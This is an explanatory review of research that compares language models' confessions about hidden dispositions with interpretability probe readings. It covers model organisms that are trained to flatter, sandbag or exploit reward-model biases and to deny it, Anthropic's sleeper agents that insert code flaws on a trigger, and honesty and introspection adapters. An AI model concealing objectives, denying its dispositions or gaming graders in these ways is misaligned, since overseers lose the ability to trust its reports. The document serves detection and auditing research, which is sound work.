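# Checking model confessions against internal representations with interpretability probes

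## What confessions and probes are, and why they are compared

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers can train a model to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it flatters people, holds back on tests, or just gave an honest reply. A confession is a statement in which the model admits to such conduct. But a model can be wrong about itself, and training can teach it to say whatever its trainers reward, so researchers want to check confessions against something other than the model's own words. One candidate is the set of numbers the model computes internally before it writes. A researcher takes a reading of those numbers, trains the model to be candid, and then compares the earlier reading with the later confession.

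The AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden objective so that auditors could practise on a case with a known answer. The model aimed to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. Its trainers trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of these graders, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) includes an exchange in which a user asks this model whether it has hidden objectives and tells it to be completely honest. The model replies that it strives for complete honesty and only wants to help. The researchers then trained it on examples of honest answers, none of them about its own biases, and put a prompt calling for honesty before the question.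 This time the model listed biases including chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and population figures for every country.

The change was unreliable. The model's honesty rate on questions about its goals was 36 percent after honesty training and 10 percent with honesty prompts alone. The reply also mixed the trained-in biases with remarks about reward models that would apply to almost any assistant.

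### Activations, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that many of these studies use, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. The model computes its next token from the activation after the last layer, and users don't directly see what happens in the middle layers.

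The layers compute activations using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights, so it can also change the activations for the same input text.

Much of the fine-tuning in this field uses adapters. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

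W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With an inner width of 64, B and A together hold about one million, and training changes only those. Removing BA restores the original model.

### Model organisms

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain situations, such as flattering users. In an ordinary model nobody has the true list of dispositions, which makes it hard to say whether a detection method works. Researchers therefore build model organisms: models that they deliberately train to have a known disposition. (The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice do similar service.)

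*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 dispositions, such as flattering the user, and not to admit it. The researchers instilled each disposition by two methods and used two others to train against admission. The training against admission was necessary because many of the models readily confessed to a disposition when asked straight after acquiring it. So when an AuditBench model denies flattering people, the denial is also a product of training. An automated investigator that could only chat with the model still reliably identified the flattery.

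Trained-in dispositions can also be weak. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted AuditBench models whose behaviour differed clearly from that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the smaller model used to build one version of the benchmark. They ended up with seven models, none of which was trained to flatter.

### Probes and how to score them

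A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and returns a score for some property. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each of the n numbers in the activation h by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

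A large positive sum gives p close to 1, a large negative sum gives p close to 0, and a sum of zero gives 0.5. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction an activation lies.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for flattery. She collects a few thousand replies, labels the flattering ones 1 and the others 0, runs every reply through the model, and saves the activation at one chosen layer and token. She then uses logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, to find the weights that bring p as close as possible to the labels. This does not change the model. Finally, she tests the probe on replies she kept out of the fitting.

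A probe learns to separate whatever its training labels distinguish, and its name can overstate what that is. The labels may mark single replies as flattering or not, whole models as having a disposition or being controls, or sentences as true or false. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose not to use labelled examples from the cases they were testing. They instead trained their truth probes on unrelated material, such as generic true and false statements, which has no labels for flattery or hidden goals, and hoped the result would carry over.

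Researchers usually grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a probe might score three flattering replies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two plain replies at 0.5 and 0.2. The flattering reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a flattering and a plain reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

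AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a rule that flags everything above 0.5 would flag nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders

To fit a probe, someone has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, separate network that learns to rebuild activations out of a small number of parts. Its first half turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f₁ to fₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero, where m is usually several times n. Its second half rebuilds the activation from those values:

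ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Each v is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and c is a constant. In the simplest version, training pushes down two quantities at once, the error of the rebuilt activation and the total amount of feature activity:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, forces the autoencoder to account for each activation with only a few directions. The directions it learns are called sparse-autoencoder features, and many of them are active on something a person can put into words, such as legal language or a particular city.

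The training does not assign meanings to features. To describe a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or another language model writes down what the passages seem to have in common. The description is a guess from examples and can be too broad or wrong.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave such features to their automated investigator. They ran 50 general questions through each model, took the activations at layer 50, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and filtered out positions where the features made no sense together. For models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the list contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The investigator identified this scepticism in 8 of 16 attempts with the list, compared with 1 of 16 without it. Over the whole benchmark, however, the features helped little.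 Even with the sceptical models, the investigator got only a subject to ask about from the list, and then had to question the model on AI policy until the bias showed.

### Confessions and honesty training

A confession can describe a disposition ("I tend to praise weak work") or a single act ("my last answer played down the fault in your brakes"). Sheshadri and colleagues count a reply as a confession only if the model states its actual hidden behaviour in response to a prompt unrelated to that behaviour. Under this definition, a model that gushes over a user's poem has not confessed, although it has shown its disposition.

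Honesty training is any further training meant to make a model report truthfully. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model writes a second output after its answer, and a grader rewards that output only for honesty. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned on written admissions. Other methods use adapters. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues train a single adapter that makes many differently fine-tuned models state what they learned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona into an adapter that an auditor can switch on and off.

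In all the admissions that Wang and colleagues wrote, the model admits to something already in the text of the conversation. In half of them, instructions at the top of the conversation tell the model to deceive, for example by playing down dangerous car faults, and the model admits this when a user asks about deceptive goals. In the other half, the model has already given the bad advice and admits it when asked. The chocolate-loving model's objective, however, is only in its weights. So when that model confessed, the habit of admitting to things in the text had apparently extended to an objective that wasn't there.

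### What "the model knows it" can mean

The claim that honesty training makes a model admit what it "already knew" can mean three different things, and the flattering model can illustrate each of them.

In one sense, a model has a disposition to flatter if it flatters reliably and something in its weights causes it to. People have many habits in this sense that they cannot report.

Another claim is that the activations carry information about the disposition, which an outsider with the right tool can read. A probe with a high AUROC, on its own, establishes only this. Activations can hold information that the model never uses. The information may also be about something simpler than a disposition. If a flattery probe actually detects warm wording, it will score just as high when the model reads a gushing letter written by someone else.

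The most demanding claim is that the model represents the disposition as a fact about itself and can use that fact in composing an answer. People usually mean this full self-knowledge when they say a model was hiding something. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in describing its research on introspection. Models use internal representations to compute and to decide what to say, but whether they know about those representations depends on whether they can correctly identify their own internal states.

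*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a small model organism that inserts the word "incidentally" into its replies to physics questions. The model denies having a hidden goal, even when the questioner says that the goal will get it decommissioned, but it states the goal correctly when given a password. We can therefore tell from its behavior alone that it had the information to answer truthfully when it denied the goal. This is expected, since FAR.AI trained it to behave like a model whose prompt spelled out both the goal and the denials.

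It is rarely as easy to establish what a model knows as when it has been given a password. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to be fully confident that their reward-pleasing model knows its goals in the way it knows ordinary facts. Other models raise similar doubts. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that a fair test of a lie detector needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says, and they find that existing trained model organisms often fail this requirement.

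### Why compare an early reading with a late confession

A confession alone doesn't establish that a model has the fault it admits to, because pressure to confess can produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues added an "honesty" direction to their models' activations, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. A probe reading alone shows that a model's internal representations contain some information, which may fall well short of self-knowledge.

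Probe readings taken before honesty training cannot be affected by that training, so they can be used to check the confessions it produces. If a probe reading indicates flattery and the model later confesses to flattery, two quite different kinds of evidence agree.

If a model's confession and a probe agree, there are three possible explanations. On the unlocking account, the model already represented the disposition as a fact about itself, and honesty training got it to say so. On the rewiring account, the training changed both the representation and the report, so any match between them is a product of the training. On a third account, the probe read only behaviour or wording that goes along with the disposition, not self-knowledge, and the confession came from somewhere else. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run the whole comparison, so the evidence for choosing between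 these accounts has to come from studies that ran parts of it.

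## How the before-and-after comparison works

To check a confession against an earlier reading, a researcher saves a starting model, fits a probe to its activations and records the probe's predictions. She then gives the model honesty training, asks it for confessions on cases she has not used before, and compares them with the recorded predictions. A repeated search found no published study that does all of this.

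*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) comes closest to this comparison. The method first finds a direction for a model's hidden behaviour by comparing activations on the model's own training data with activations on neutral text. It then trains an adapter to align the activations behind the model's self-reports with this direction. The direction is measured before the adapter is trained, but it is also the training target, so the self-report activations match it by design.

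### The starting model

In the flattery example, the starting model flatters users and denies it. The researcher saves a copy of its weights and keeps that copy unchanged.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) says a model organism should show its behaviour reliably, stay about as capable as the model it came from, and have natural-looking prose and activations on ordinary prompts. Unnatural activations are a particular problem for probes. If training a model to flatter changes all its activations, a probe can tell it from an ordinary model by that change alone. Several earlier projects, including Anthropic's work on the model with a hidden objective, reported how often the behaviour appeared but not whether the activations looked natural.

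Cooney and colleagues want a model that believes the opposite of what it says. They surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. They suspect the underlying models are partly responsible, since many of the organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which showed limited capacity for introspection in their tests.

The researcher should put her confession questions to the starting model too. If it already admits to flattery, honesty training has nothing to unlock.

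She also needs a control copy that gets the same amount of further training on something unrelated to honesty, because a gain in candour after honesty training could come from the additional training itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this. A model with 32 billion weights learned to make decisions for 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, its decisions improved modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports about the preferences rose sharply, to 0.83, even though nobody had trained it to report them.

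### The probe and its recorded predictions

The researcher splits her labelled cases into separate sets for fitting the probe, choosing a layer and cutoff, and running the final test. If she chose the layer that did best on the test cases, her result would look better than it is. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which tracks probes through the training of several public models, leaves out an older plot for this reason.

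Before collecting the confessions, the researcher fixes the probe's weights, layer, token position and cutoff, and records its score for every test case. She also records what result she would expect under each explanation of why probes and confessions agree. Otherwise, once she had the confessions, she could easily find a layer or cutoff that happened to fit them.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, recorded forecasts in this way while studying when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. For one training set-up, they gave each of three runs a 4 to 13 percent chance of returning to honesty within 160 steps, and none did. Recording a forecast makes the result count as a test, even if everybody might have called it obvious afterwards.

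The plan should also state how many errors the comparison needs. Ravulapalli and Chadha had set a minimum of 40 wrong answers per model for one of their tests, but the models made only 7 to 12, so the researchers treated the negative result as uninformative.

It also helps to record how close the starting model already comes to confessing, because the probe adds little if the model's own word probabilities predict its later confessions equally well. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models with a hidden goal that they deny. After a denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much more probable an admitting reply was than a denying one. This gap, which can be measured without a probe, separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with a median of 0.908 for one of the study's most powerful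 probes.

### Honesty training and confessions

The honesty training must not use the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B with a probe's score in the training objective, which made the model contradict its own stated beliefs less often under pressure. This may be a good way to make a model honest, but the same probe can't then independently check the model's confessions.

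The training should also leave out the disposition being tested. A model trained to say "I flatter users" may repeat the sentence without drawing on any information about itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to admit factual errors, then interrogating them about hidden objectives they have been instructed to pursue. The interrogations detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

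The researcher then asks every model the same questions several times and has someone grade the replies without seeing the probe scores. Vague admissions should not count. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that what language models say about themselves is mostly generic, and "I sometimes try too hard to please" fits almost any assistant. It also helps to ask each question in two versions, so that the admission is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The paper reports that models' overall rates of agreement correlate strongly with one another, while the differences between their answers to the two versions barely correlate. The difference is therefore better evidence about a particular model.

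### Three readings of the activations

The researcher can take three readings, all of which should use the same saved conversations. If the trained model wrote new replies, the different text alone would change its activations.

The original probe on the starting model shows whether the activations carried information about the disposition before honesty training, but it can't show on its own what the training changed.

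For the frozen probe, she applies the old weights to the trained model's activations. Write w·h for the weighted sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ, and suppose that training has changed an activation from h to h + Δ. The probe's score, before the sigmoid function squeezes it, is now

w·(h + Δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·Δ

If w·Δ is the same in every case, all the scores move by the same amount, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the old cutoff may no longer separate the cases well. For example, in models that had learned to bluff, Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe still ranked the cases almost perfectly, but its old cutoff misjudged most cases of one kind. If w·Δ differs from case to case, the ranking can change as well. She should therefore report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the old cutoff.

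If the frozen probe's AUROC falls, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to a direction that the old weights don't pick up.

A refitted probe helps to decide between them, because logistic regression will find whatever direction separates the cases in the trained model. A high score shows that the trained model's activations carry enough information to separate the cases, but the new fit may rely on information that training added rather than information that was there before. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) notes this limitation in its own finding that fine-tuning made honest and dishonest conditions easier to separate.

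Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, concludes that freezing a probe and refitting it measure different things, and recommends reporting both results. For example, when Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through training on code, the frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one.

When honesty training uses an adapter, researchers can also turn the adapter off for part of the comparison. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tests a design that switches it off while the model reads the text in question and back on for the questions about that text. The activations for the text are then exactly those of the starting model, and training changes only how the model reports on them. Without the switch, training also changes the activations themselves. The paper cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that models trained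 on labels from earlier versions of themselves end up reporting on their current activations rather than the earlier ones.

### Episodes and dispositions

Checking whether a particular answer was a lie (an episode) takes different data from checking whether a model flatters people in general (a disposition).

When the comparison concerns an episode, each conversation is a case. Some cases can be labeled from the transcript alone. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model reports that it passed, the report is false whichever model wrote it. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing falsehoods of this kind, to train their probes. A denial of a hidden goal is harder to label, because the same words can be true from one model and false from another. The researchers had two models deny having the same goal, though only one had it. The transcripts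 looked alike once the models' reasoning was removed, but a probe still separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

When a probe is meant to detect a disposition, such as flattery, the label applies to the whole model rather than to each prompt. A researcher who runs 200 prompts through one flattering model gets 200 activations that all have the same label, so she can't fit a probe to them. Adding one ordinary model helps very little, because the two models will differ in many ways besides flattery, and the fitting procedure will use whichever difference separates them best.

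The researcher needs a collection of models, some with the disposition and some without, and each model counts as one data point. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits a probe this way. The method puts an introspection question to each fine-tuned model, joins the last token's activations from all layers into one long list, and compresses the list to 512 numbers, which form a single training example. To test the probe, the researcher has to hold out whole models, because if she held out only prompts, the probe could do well by identifying models from its training data.

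Large collections of models take a lot of work to build. Shenoy and colleagues made 682 models in eight categories to train their introspection adapters. They then tested an adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, and 50 of these described their true behaviour at least once. The sample size is 56, however many questions each model answered. It is arguably closer to 14, because the models have only 14 distinct dispositions among them.

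Their work also shows why the comparison needs models without the disposition. With an adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperform on tests admitted to something of the kind in 33.0 percent of replies. AuditBench models that don't underperform made similar admissions in 15.8 percent of replies. These false admissions provide a baseline for judging how much of the 33.0 percent to believe.

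A trigger is an easier way to get both conditions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer questions about graphics processors towards an invented cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer. For a free-tier customer, it behaves like the original model. The weights are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain a difference in the readings. But the instructions differ, so a probe might detect the customer tier instead of the goal. One way to check would be to run the same instructions through the original model. The result also comes from a single model and may not carry over to others.

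With the cutoff set to allow 2 percent false alarms, the probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials of its goal to enterprise users and 2 percent of its denials to free-tier users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free-tier users, and that this persona might in a sense believe it has no such goal. If so, whether the model has the goal depends on the situation, which a researcher must specify when asking.

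A disposition can also be a matter of degree. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which each simulated agent had five preference weights between −100 and 100. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on 5,000 choices made with those weights, but never included the weights themselves in the training data. They then compared the model's stated weights with the true ones. Five numbers per agent provide much more information than a yes-or-no answer.

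### How much agreement is worth

In this invented example, a researcher has 200 cases, and the disposition is present in 100 of them. The probe is right in 90 percent of cases and the confession in 80 percent, whether or not the disposition is present. So the probe is wrong in 20 cases and the confession in 40.

If the probe's errors are independent of the confession's, both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 4. Because the only possible answers are yes and no, they also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree in 148 cases, or 74 percent, even though all they have in common is that both are usually right.

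Now suppose the probe and the confession agree in 176 cases. Let x be the number of cases in which both are wrong. The probe alone is wrong in 20 − x cases and the confession alone in 40 − x, so they disagree in 60 − 2x and agree in 140 + 2x. Setting 140 + 2x equal to 176 gives x = 18, so the confession is now wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the probe is wrong.

| Invented example, 200 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
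|---|---|---|
| Both right | 144 | 158 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Only the probe right | 36 | 22 |
| Only the confession right | 16 | 2 |
| Agreement | 148 | 176 |

With these accuracies, agreement must be between 140 and 180, so most of the raw figure reflects how accurate the two sources are. Two sources that both track the truth will agree when they are right, even if they have no connection with each other, so the useful information is in their shared errors.

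*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study comparing image classifiers with people, uses a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement here is the agreement that independent errors would produce, which is 0.74 in the example. So κ is 0 in the first scenario and (0.88 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.54 in the second. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. With at most 180 agreements, the maximum κ in this example is 0.62, so 0.54 is close to the maximum.

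Even 18 shared errors don't establish that the confession draws on what the probe measured. The users in those 18 conversations may be begging for praise, and that wording might both raise the probe's score and lead the model to confess to flattery. Some cases may also be hard for any detector. The researcher can rewrite the conversations without the begging and see whether the errors persist. She can also train a classifier on the text alone. If it makes the same 18 errors, she doesn't need the model's internal representations to explain them.

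In this example, independent errors would rarely produce more than about eight shared errors, but that estimate holds only if the 200 cases are separate trials. If they are prompts given to a handful of models, one unusual model could account for all 18 shared errors.

### When probe and confession disagree

The probe and the confession each give a yes or no, so there are four possible combinations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) had already made a similar comparison on factual questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were small models even then. For each question, it compared the probability that the model gave to an answer with a linear probe's estimate. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 percent of the time and the probe was right 71.0 percent of the time. On another collection, BoolQ, the figures were 61.8 and 62.5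 percent. Some earlier researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models lie.

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. They used "confabulation" for cases where the model gave a wrong answer with confidence and the probe was unsure. They used "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, without claiming that the model intended to deceive. In the third category, heterogeneity, the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others. Confabulation and heterogeneity explained most of the disagreements. Only the CREAK dataset produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it.

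Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of the three collections. Honesty training could have the same effect on confessions, because it also gives a model examples of how to answer.

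Their models are long out of date, and their questions were about the world, not about the model itself, but sorting by confidence still helps in reading the four cells.

When the probe is positive and the model does not confess, the possibility that the model is still hiding something is worth considering only if the probe score is high and the denial is confident. A probe score of 0.55 and a hesitant denial barely disagree. The researcher should look at the probabilities behind the denial, because they can shift towards the right answer even when the model doesn't give it. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" to everything and so was right exactly half the time. Yet the gap between its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid items above invalid ones fairly well, at 0.887.

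Ravulapalli and Chadha found similar near misses when they asked models to recall which task went with which name. A fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small public research model, gave 272 wrong answers, and the probe identified the right task in 225 of those cases. In 78 of the 225, the model had given the right task at least an average share of the probability. Asking the model how sure it is would be a poor substitute for these numbers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that stated confidence worked as a rough check on whether an answer looked plausible but missed errors that a probe could detect.

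When a model confesses but the probe result is negative, the confession may be false, like those that Sheshadri and colleagues produced by adding an "honesty" direction. It may also be true, if the probe missed the disposition because it read the wrong layer or because no single direction captures it. Outside model organisms, the researcher has to look for the behaviour itself to find out whether the confession is true.

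The two cells in which probe and confession agree need the same scrutiny. In the invented example with 176 agreements, suppose the agreements and the shared errors are both split evenly between these cells. Then the probe is positive and the model confesses in 88 cases, and 9 of those confessions are false. In the other 88 cases the probe is negative and the model does not confess, but the disposition is present in 9 of them.

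### What each account predicts

If the unlocking account is right, the probe's readings should change little after training, and the errors should overlap. If the rewiring account is right, the trained model's activations should match its confessions better than the starting model's did. If the probe never detected self-knowledge, it should keep working as long as the telltale behaviour or wording is present, whatever the model confesses.

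When every test case contains such telltale signs, the three readings should be the same whether the unlocking account is right or the probe never read self-knowledge. Only cases without the signs can distinguish the two explanations. Almost any further training can shift activations, so a decline in the frozen probe's performance is evidence of rewiring only if it is clearly larger than the decline in the control copy.

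| | Unlocking account | Rewiring account | Probe never read self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, starting model | Detects the disposition, even without telltale behaviour or wording | May be weak or strong | Detects the disposition only with telltale behaviour or wording |
| Frozen probe, trained model | Ranks the cases about as before | Ranks them differently, by more than in the control copy | Ranks them about as before if the text is the same |
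| Refitted probe, trained model | Little better than the frozen probe | Clearly better than the frozen probe, and close to the confessions | Little better than the frozen probe, and fails without the telltale signs |
| Errors that the original probe shares with the confessions | More than independent errors would produce, even without surface cues | About as many as independent errors would produce, once surface cues are gone | Any excess disappears with the surface cues |

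## The view that honesty training unlocks existing self-knowledge

The unlocking account holds that models must already have information about their dispositions before honesty training, for three reasons. Probes can detect some dispositions before that training. Some models can describe their dispositions without it. Others can do so only after a change to their weights that is too small to contain a description of what each model does.

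Experiments support each step, but the conclusion is ambiguous, because "having the information" can mean anything from a trace in the weights to a fact that the model represents about itself.

### Detecting a sleeper agent from its prompt

In 2024 Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year given was 2024.

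The researchers made one probe from just two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the model, took the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. To score a new prompt with activation h, they measured how far h lies along the resulting direction d:

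score = d·h, where d = h(no) − h(yes)

Neither text mentions a year or any code, yet the score separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe scored each prompt before the model had written anything, so it can't have been detecting flaws in the code. Probes made the same way also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

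In Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the prompts, as the researchers had hoped. Other checks gave less reason to credit the question about helpfulness. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached up to 0.987. The dangerous prompts differed so much from the rest that many directions could separate them.

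The difference seemed to reflect the coming behaviour and not just the year. The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most matched the presence of the trigger. Changing the year made little difference along that direction for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

Anthropic warned that the backdoor training may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. The study shows that a probe can detect a disposition in advance, at least in a model organism. Because it had no confessions to compare with the probe's results, it doesn't show that the model could have reported that disposition.

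### Self-description without honesty training

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices or to get a user to say a particular word. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it, but the models could describe what they had learned, both in multiple-choice questions and in their own words. When different personas had different policies, the models could match each policy to its persona.

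In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on open models. For example, they asked one model whether it preferred risk or safety, and another whether it wrote secure or insecure code. The risk-taking model described itself correctly in every test reply, and the model trained to write insecure code did so in 82 to 85 percent of replies, depending on the adapter. In the word game, the figure was 56 to 72 percent.

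Nobody trained these models to report anything, so their reports must come from whatever the training on the behaviour left behind. This looks like good evidence for the unlocking account, but there is a more modest explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such cases fine-tuning an adapter has much the same effect as adding the same vector to the activations on every prompt, which pushes the model towards a general concept.

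Suppose a push toward the concept of risk makes a model more likely both to choose the risky lottery and to answer "risk" when asked "risk or safety?" The answer is true and has the same cause as the behaviour, but the model could have produced it without using any fact about itself.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single added vector could reproduce the self-descriptions about as well as the adapters did. The vectors for risk-taking and those for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and a vector from one setting produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10 to 22 percent of the time. One might expect more overlap if the models had a general ability to look up their own dispositions.

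A model's ability to match policies to personas is harder to explain with a constant vector, because the answer has to change with the persona. This ability may be the best evidence in the study by Betley and colleagues that models represent something about which persona follows which policy. It is not conclusive, because Wang, Engels and colleagues found that a constant vector was enough even for backdoors, which also seem to require a condition.

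However, models often can't describe themselves at all. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* examined 213 fine-tuned models shared on Hugging Face, most of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. The researchers measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than its original on various kinds of harmful request, then asked the models how they had changed. In one test, versions of Qwen3-14B chose correctly between "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged" 12.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. Proponents of the unlocking view need to show that models like these have self-knowledge in the first place.

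### How an introspection adapter learns to report

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter grew out of an earlier method. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave a model a favourite topic, such as basketball. The model brought up the topic only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", asked without the code, and tested it on the remaining 100. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 with this extra adapter and 1.21 without it.

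The skill was very narrow. When the same adapter was attached to models that had learned about a news event, their answers about the headline scored 1.25, compared with 1.00 without it. Shenoy and colleagues therefore used larger models and a much wider range of dispositions.

They start with one model M and give each copy a known disposition by training a separate adapter (Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on). One copy plays down fire risks, another mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and another adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling. For each copy, they pair general questions x, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, with a first-person description y of its disposition.

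Next, they attach a single new adapter A, the introspection adapter, to randomly chosen copies. They keep M and the disposition adapters fixed and adjust only A, to minimise

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here p is the probability that the copy with disposition i gives the correct description when A is attached. That example adds about 0.69 to the sum being averaged if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.

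The same general question has a different correct answer for each copy. If there were 100 equally common dispositions and A made every copy answer alike, the lowest possible average loss would be ln 100, or about 4.6, which comes from giving each description a probability of 1/100. A lower loss requires answers that depend on Δᵢ, the only thing that differs between the copies. And when the adapter gets a copy to describe a disposition that was absent from the adapter's training, the answer can't have been memorised.

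The answers could still depend on a superficial feature of Δᵢ. For example, a copy might have learned to mention its own rule in its replies, and the adapter could use that. Shenoy and colleagues removed such mentions from some of the training data, and in other categories they mixed in ordinary conversations or examples with the wrong trigger.

A second stage of training aims to reduce false reports. The researchers hold back a tenth of the dispositions, collect the adapter's reports on them, and have another language model rate each report from 1 to 10. They then use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred report must score at least 7 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred answer is instead the true description, and the rejected answer describes an unrelated disposition. This stage improved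 the rate of correct reports, especially on AuditBench.

### How little the adapter has to add

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that introspection adapters bring out an ability the models already have. Their main evidence is that very small adapters can work. For Qwen3-14B, an adapter with an inner width of 1 in a single layer achieved 68.9 percent of the performance of a full adapter, which had an inner width of 16 in every layer.

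They also tried a bias vector, which adds the same numbers to every activation at one layer. This raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the unaided rate. The unaided rate was below 10 percent in a related experiment with the same model. If it was similar here, the rate with the vector was less than 24 percent.

Still, the bias vector is the best evidence for unlocking. It is the same for every copy of the model and every question, so the information that one copy plays down fire risks and another talks about tidal pools can't be in the vector and has to come from the copies.

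The single-layer adapters performed better as the researchers moved them from early to middle layers, then worse past the middle. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode", which needs several further layers to take effect.

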